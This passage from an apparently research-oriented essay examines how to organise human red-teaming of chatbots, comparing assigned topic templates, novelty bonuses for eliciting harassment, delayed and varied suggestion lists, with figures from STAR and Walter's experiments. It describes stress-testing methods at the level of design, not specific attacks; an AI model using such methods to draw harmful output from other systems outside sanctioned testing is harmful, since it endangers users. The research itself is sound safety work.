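Time spent testing needs a separate control. Testers with a list would spend the first half-hour on the suggestions and the second on topics of their own. A comparison group would spend the first half-hour testing an unrelated subject and the second on its own topics, so that both groups started their own search equally practised and tired. Suppose the results for tenants' rights were as follows.

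| Group | Share who test tenants' rights |
|---|---|
| List includes it | 50% |
| No list, one hour for own topics | 30% |
| No list, half an hour for own topics | 22% |
| List leaves it out, half an hour for own topics | 15% |

Putting the topic on the list raises its rate from 30% to 50%. Leaving it off a list of other topics lowers the rate from 30% to 15%, which is displacement. Lack of time alone would account for eight of those 15 percentage points. The other seven would be evidence of anchoring, because both groups had the same half-hour and so time can't explain them.

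The topics that testers added themselves could then help to separate fixation from hindered recall, since only fixation should make them resemble the list.

Researchers would need about 120 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one topic's coverage from 30% to 15%. Pooling results across topics would reduce this number, since every tester with a list has 20 topics missing from it. To test the effect of a topic appearing on a list, the researchers could redraw each tester's list at random and recalculate the difference. To compare testers with and without lists, they would shuffle whole testers between the groups, as before.

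Feffer and colleagues did something similar to part of this design by varying the harm named in red-teaming instructions, but they used AI agents and measured how often attacks succeeded. The proposal's fixed half-hours are a weakness, because testers normally move back and forth between a list and their own ideas, and a suggestion might influence them more while it is still on the screen. Some testers could work with the list visible throughout, although this would control for time less exactly.

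## Ways to give testers ideas without narrowing their search

An organiser can assign topics, pay testers for finding something new, hold suggestions back until testers have used their own ideas, or give different people different suggestions. Researchers have tried assigning topics and paying for novelty with hundreds of red-teamers. The evidence on delaying and varying suggestions comes mostly from other creative tasks, so applying it to red-teaming involves some guesswork.

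### Assigning what to test

The most direct way to stop testers crowding into the same topics is to tell each of them what to test. *STAR* describes how researchers from Google and Google DeepMind did this in January 2024 with 225 red-teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program filled in a template to write separate instructions for each conversation. The instructions specified which safety policy rule to make the model break, how hard to push, and a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group to target. Testers chose the exact topic themselves but had to do so before they started.

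Because the program picked the settings at random, testers covered combinations they might never have chosen. Their attacks covered groups defined by race, gender or both fairly evenly, except for three groups from which the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants. This was useful because the model treated some combinations of race and gender differently than the separate effects of each would predict. Members of a targeted group were no better than outsiders at making the model fail, so organisers may not need to match testers to topics. But members were more likely to judge a response to be hate speech, so matching raters to topics may still be worthwhile.

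The researchers compared their conversations with samples from Anthropic's dataset and from a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, both of which had more open-ended instructions. They sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters and published the counts, so we can calculate how evenly each exercise covered the clusters. The last column uses the entropy measure from the previous section.

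| Exercise | Share in its three largest clusters | As varied as an equal division among |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56% | 9.8 clusters |
| Anthropic | 52% | 10.7 clusters |
| DEF CON | 43% | 12.8 clusters |
| All three pooled | 26% | 16.5 clusters |

By this measure, STAR's coverage was slightly narrower than that of the open-ended exercises. That is reasonable for a template that concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes. The largest clusters were about gender and race bias, racism, and medicine. The results are therefore good evidence that assignment moves testers to where the organiser wants them, but much weaker evidence that it broadens the search. The pooled figure is more encouraging because exercises with different instructions reached different areas, although they also differed in their testers and the models they attacked.

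When testers are assigned what to look for from a template, they also all tend to miss what it leaves out. The researchers had a fourth sample, made up of conversations that real users had flagged for bad model behavior. About 13% of these fell into a cluster about software and image analysis, but none of STAR's 3,976 sampled conversations did. More testers with the same template would probably not have helped. As Feffer and colleagues argue, instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. Open-ended instructions hardly did better, though, with one conversation from this cluster in Anthropic's sample and 11 in DEF CON's. STAR may have missed the cluster partly because its testers couldn't upload files, while real users often can.

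Each extra setting makes the instructions harder to follow, and the researchers stopped at five. Extra settings also multiply the number of combinations. Ten rules, three levels of pressure, five uses and 20 groups would make 3,000 combinations, so 8,360 conversations would provide fewer than three tests of each on average. A fixed assignment may also keep specialists from using what they know, so *STAR* recommends that they treat the generated instructions as inspiration.

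### Paying for novelty

An organiser could pay testers more for failures unlike those others have found, instead of assigning topics. The organiser wouldn't need to list topics in advance, so testers could in principle find ones the organiser had never considered.

Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), reports two experiments on this idea, conducted with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 521 people for the first experiment and 554 for the second. Each person had three chats to get Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with loose safeguards, to produce harassing text.

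Software scored every reply for harassment, from 0 to 1. It also scored each reply's novelty by measuring the distance between its embedding and the nearest embedding of an earlier reply to anyone in the same group. A reply almost identical to an earlier one scored close to 0. Earlier replies in the same chat didn't count, so testers could refine an attack without lowering their novelty scores.

The control group saw only the harassment score, and its bonus depended on the highest score in each chat. The other group saw harassment and novelty scores, and its bonus depended on their product. In the first experiment, this group earned less for the same harassment score, which might have discouraged people. The researchers therefore shifted the novelty scale to run from 1 to 2 in the second experiment.

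Suppose a reply scores 0.6 for harassment and 0.4 for novelty. A tester in the control group would earn 60% of the full bonus in either experiment. A tester with novelty pay would earn 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% in the first experiment. In the second, the tester would earn 0.6 × 1.4 = 84% if the shift added 1 to the novelty score. If novelty pay had the same effect in both experiments, low pay would be unlikely to explain that effect.

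The table shows the averages for the reply in each chat with the highest product of the two scores, using the original novelty scale.

| | First experiment, control | First experiment, novelty pay | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

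Paying for novelty reduced harassment by about a quarter and barely changed novelty, so the combined score fell by about a fifth. The evidence for the fall in harassment is fairly strong (p = 0.005 and 0.016). The evidence for the fall in the combined score, which Walter calls a "backfiring effect", is weaker. The researchers had predicted a rise, so a two-sided test is fairer, and it gives p = 0.050 and 0.074. Still, the results of the two experiments agree, and neither showed any sign of the predicted benefit.

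Walter attributes this result to the difficulty of pursuing two goals at once. Testers paid for novelty usually drew less harassment from the model even when they used the same tactics as the control group, which supports this explanation. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because both groups sent about the same number of messages in the second experiment.

But shifting the novelty scale also changed the incentive. Raising novelty from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the bonus by 67% in the first experiment but only 15% in the second. Testers in the second experiment could mostly ignore novelty without losing much money, yet harassment still fell. Perhaps just seeing a second score distracted them.

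The testers' own messages became only slightly more varied. Their average distance from the centre of their group rose by 0.3% in the first experiment and 0.2% in the second. The two groups also largely overlapped, as their centres were only about 5% as far apart as a typical message was from its own group's centre. This difference was statistically significant, but the first experiment alone had nearly 14,000 messages, enough to make a trivial difference significant. The dissertation therefore corrects an unfinished draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), which suggested that novelty pay had moved people towards "distinct areas of the semantic space". The draft also gave the sample as "over 200" in places, where the dissertation consistently gives 1,075.

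The steering may have been so weak partly because testers can learn from a low novelty score that others have already explored an area, but not where else to look. Walter suggests showing testers a map of what the group has found, or naming neglected areas. Naming areas would mean giving testers suggestions again, though these would at least be based on what the group had already tested.

Walter also recommends setting a minimum level of harm before rewarding novelty. Among replies that scored at least 0.5 for harassment, those from testers paid for novelty were 4% to 5% more novel. However, the experiments didn't make pay depend on reaching such a minimum. If novelty pay made weaker testers fall short of 0.5 more often, the remaining replies would come disproportionately from stronger testers, who might have been more original anyway. An experiment that paid for novelty only above the minimum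 would test the recommendation directly.

Both experiments also covered only harassment, so a hostile chant could count as novel if others had found only hostile jokes. The experiments don't show whether paying for novelty would lead someone testing for fraud to try medical advice.

Paying for originality has worked better in writing. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, asked 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write a sales pitch for a camera, half of them with an AI assistant. Some could earn a bonus for originality, and others for technical quality. Among those with the assistant, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied from one another but modestly lowered their quality. The stories changed in the same direction, but not significantly. People with the originality bonus kept using the assistant but copied less of its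 text. Their writing was still less varied than that of people without AI.

The two results plausibly differ because an unusual sales pitch is still usable as a pitch, while a tester finds nothing with an unusual attack that the model refuses. Jo and Raghavan also rewarded originality on its own instead of multiplying it by a second score. Their experiment is relevant to testers who copy AI suggestions, whereas Walter's participants had none to copy. Novelty pay might therefore help more alongside a tool like Weaver than it did alone, but this is a guess.

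### Holding suggestions back

Testers who receive a list of ideas at the start may never try their own. An organiser could let them work alone before sharing the list.

In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues studied when to show people ideas by asking 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities. Everyone had two rounds of five to seven minutes. Some people saw two or three ideas from GPT-4 at the start, others saw the same ideas before the second round, and a control group never saw them. Half of those who saw the ideas saw them under the heading "AI-generated ideas", and the rest saw them under "Ideas from others".

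Experts gave the highest ratings to proposals from people who saw the ideas early. Those who saw them early with the AI label averaged 6.01 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for the control group, and people who saw them late scored in between. But people also stayed closer to the AI's ideas when they saw them early. The average embedding distance from those ideas was 0.59 for proposals from the early group with the AI label, compared with 0.84 for the control group.

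Fan and colleagues' figures give only limited support to their conclusion that late suggestions encourage more divergent thinking. Once the late groups saw the AI's ideas, they moved towards them by as much as 0.23. The two groups with the AI label, one early and one late, were almost equal in size and together averaged 0.61. If the early group averaged 0.59, the late one must have ended at about 0.63, which is nearly as close. Waiting a round did little to reduce the influence of the suggestions once people had read them.

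Delaying the list could still help a red team, because red teams keep all their tests. In the pollution experiment, only the final proposals counted, so an idea that someone dropped after the first round was lost. If Clara tests advice to tenants before she opens the list, that topic stays covered even if she then works only from the list.

If Clara spends 20 minutes of her hour working alone, she has less time to test for malicious code, which she would never have thought of herself. She could instead spend five minutes writing down her own topics, then test from both lists. Thinking of topics is much quicker than writing tests, so this should preserve most of her ideas in little time, though it wouldn't guarantee that she tests them.

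Nobody seems to have compared early and late suggestions among red-teamers.

People also stayed closer to ideas labelled as coming from AI than to the same ideas attributed to others, with average distances of 0.61 and 0.73. This doesn't justify hiding where suggestions come from, because that would mislead testers, and 64% of the people who saw "Ideas from others" suspected an AI anyway.

### Giving testers different lists

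A list reduces a group's coverage most when everyone has the same one. Suppose an organiser has 40 suggested topics and ten testers. Each tester receives ten topics and has time for five, which they pick at random.

If all the lists are the same, the group can cover no more than ten topics. If each list is a random ten of the 40, a given tester has a one-in-eight chance of testing a given topic, so the group covers on average

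40 × (1 − (7/8)^10) ≈ 29

topics. Dealing the topics out like cards, so that each appears on two or three lists, raises this to about 32.

The drawback of separate lists is that fewer people test each topic. An average of five testers try each of the ten topics on a shared list, compared with 1.25 per topic with separate lists. This matters if failures are hard to trigger. If the model has one failure to find on every topic, and a tester who tries a topic has a 50% chance of finding it, the group finds about 19 failures with separate lists and nine with a shared one. If the chance is only 10%, the figures are 4.7 and 4.0. Separate lists still do better, but only slightly, and a shared list could easily be the better choice if its ten topics were much more important than the other 30.

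Even with separate lists, each tester can still anchor on the ten suggestions they see. If a topic such as tenants' rights is missing from all 40, every list may draw testers away from it. The pool should therefore include topics that people thought of without help.

No one appears to have tested separate lists on red-teamers, but an experiment with stories supports the idea. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, ten AI characters wrote 30 plots each. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots from a single generic prompt. People who received the varied plots wrote stories as diverse as those of people who received none, although a small loss of diversity could have gone undetected. In the earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser, plots from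 a single prompt made people's stories up to 10.7% more similar. The comparison between varied and uniform plots therefore relies on two separate experiments.

Giving testers varied lists of ideas requires a varied pool to draw from. Ibrahim and colleagues compared ways to get a language model to produce 150 different ideas for stories, slogans and uses of everyday objects. One of the best was to have the model name five broad directions, then produce 30 ideas in each, while telling it to make every idea stand out from other likely answers. With GPT-5.4, this took 1.6 times as much text processing as asking 150 times. Showing the model some of its earlier ideas and asking for something different worked about as well but took up to 3.7 times as much.

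The model's new ideas were more varied when each request showed it different earlier ideas to avoid. About seven new ideas then matched the spread of all 150 from simple requests, compared with about 24 when every request showed the same three ideas to avoid. Organisers who tell everyone "we've already covered these topics" might likewise push the whole team towards the same alternatives. People may not react as models do, but giving each tester a different selection of topics to avoid would take almost no effort.

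### Rotation, mixed sources and looking beyond the list

An organiser can also change the suggestions during the exercise, for example by retiring a topic once it has had enough tests. STAR comes closest to testing this, since each conversation came with new settings, but the researchers had no comparison group with fixed instructions. Changing the suggestions makes it harder to compare success rates over time, because testers are effectively doing a different task after each change, so the organiser needs to record who saw which suggestions.

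Taking suggestions from several sources should make it less likely that all of them omit the same topic. A second AI model may help less than hoped because models learn from much of the same text, so complaints from real users are probably a better addition. In STAR's data, complaints would have led testers to software and image analysis, which all three red-teaming exercises had almost entirely missed.

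Asking testers to look beyond the list is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, telling language models to stand out made their ideas more varied, but judging by De Freitas and colleagues' review, people barely respond to such prompts. A quota might work better. If a third of the tests had to cover unlisted topics, testers would at least have time for their own ideas, though some would probably fill the quota with whatever came to mind first.

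### What each design does for one tester and for the group

The expected effects below are partly inferences, especially where no one has tried the design on red-teamers.

| Design | One tester | The group | Evidence from red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned topics | Less freedom, but reaches unfamiliar topics | Even coverage of the template, shared gaps outside it | One large exercise without a controlled comparison |
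| Novelty pay | Two goals to pursue, fewer harmful results | Little or no gain in variety | Two randomised experiments on one kind of harm |
| Unaided phase first | Uses own ideas, less time for suggestions | Keeps differences between testers | No comparison of early and late suggestions |
| Different lists | Still anchored, but to a different list | More topics, fewer testers on each | None |
| Rotating suggestions | Less repetition, less time to go deep | Effort moves to neglected topics | Only indirect, from STAR |
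| Several sources | Little change if the list stays short | Fewer shared gaps | None |
| Prompt or quota for unlisted topics | Some time for own ideas | Gains only if testers' ideas differ | None |

Some of these designs would work well together. Testers could begin by writing down their own topics, which the organiser would add to the pool before dealing out the lists. Some testers would then receive topics that are obvious to a colleague but that they would never have thought of themselves. Clara could test malicious code from her list while a colleague with no experience of renting tested advice to tenants. The organiser would still need to leave some time unassigned, because the pool would contain only topics that the testers or an AI model had suggested.
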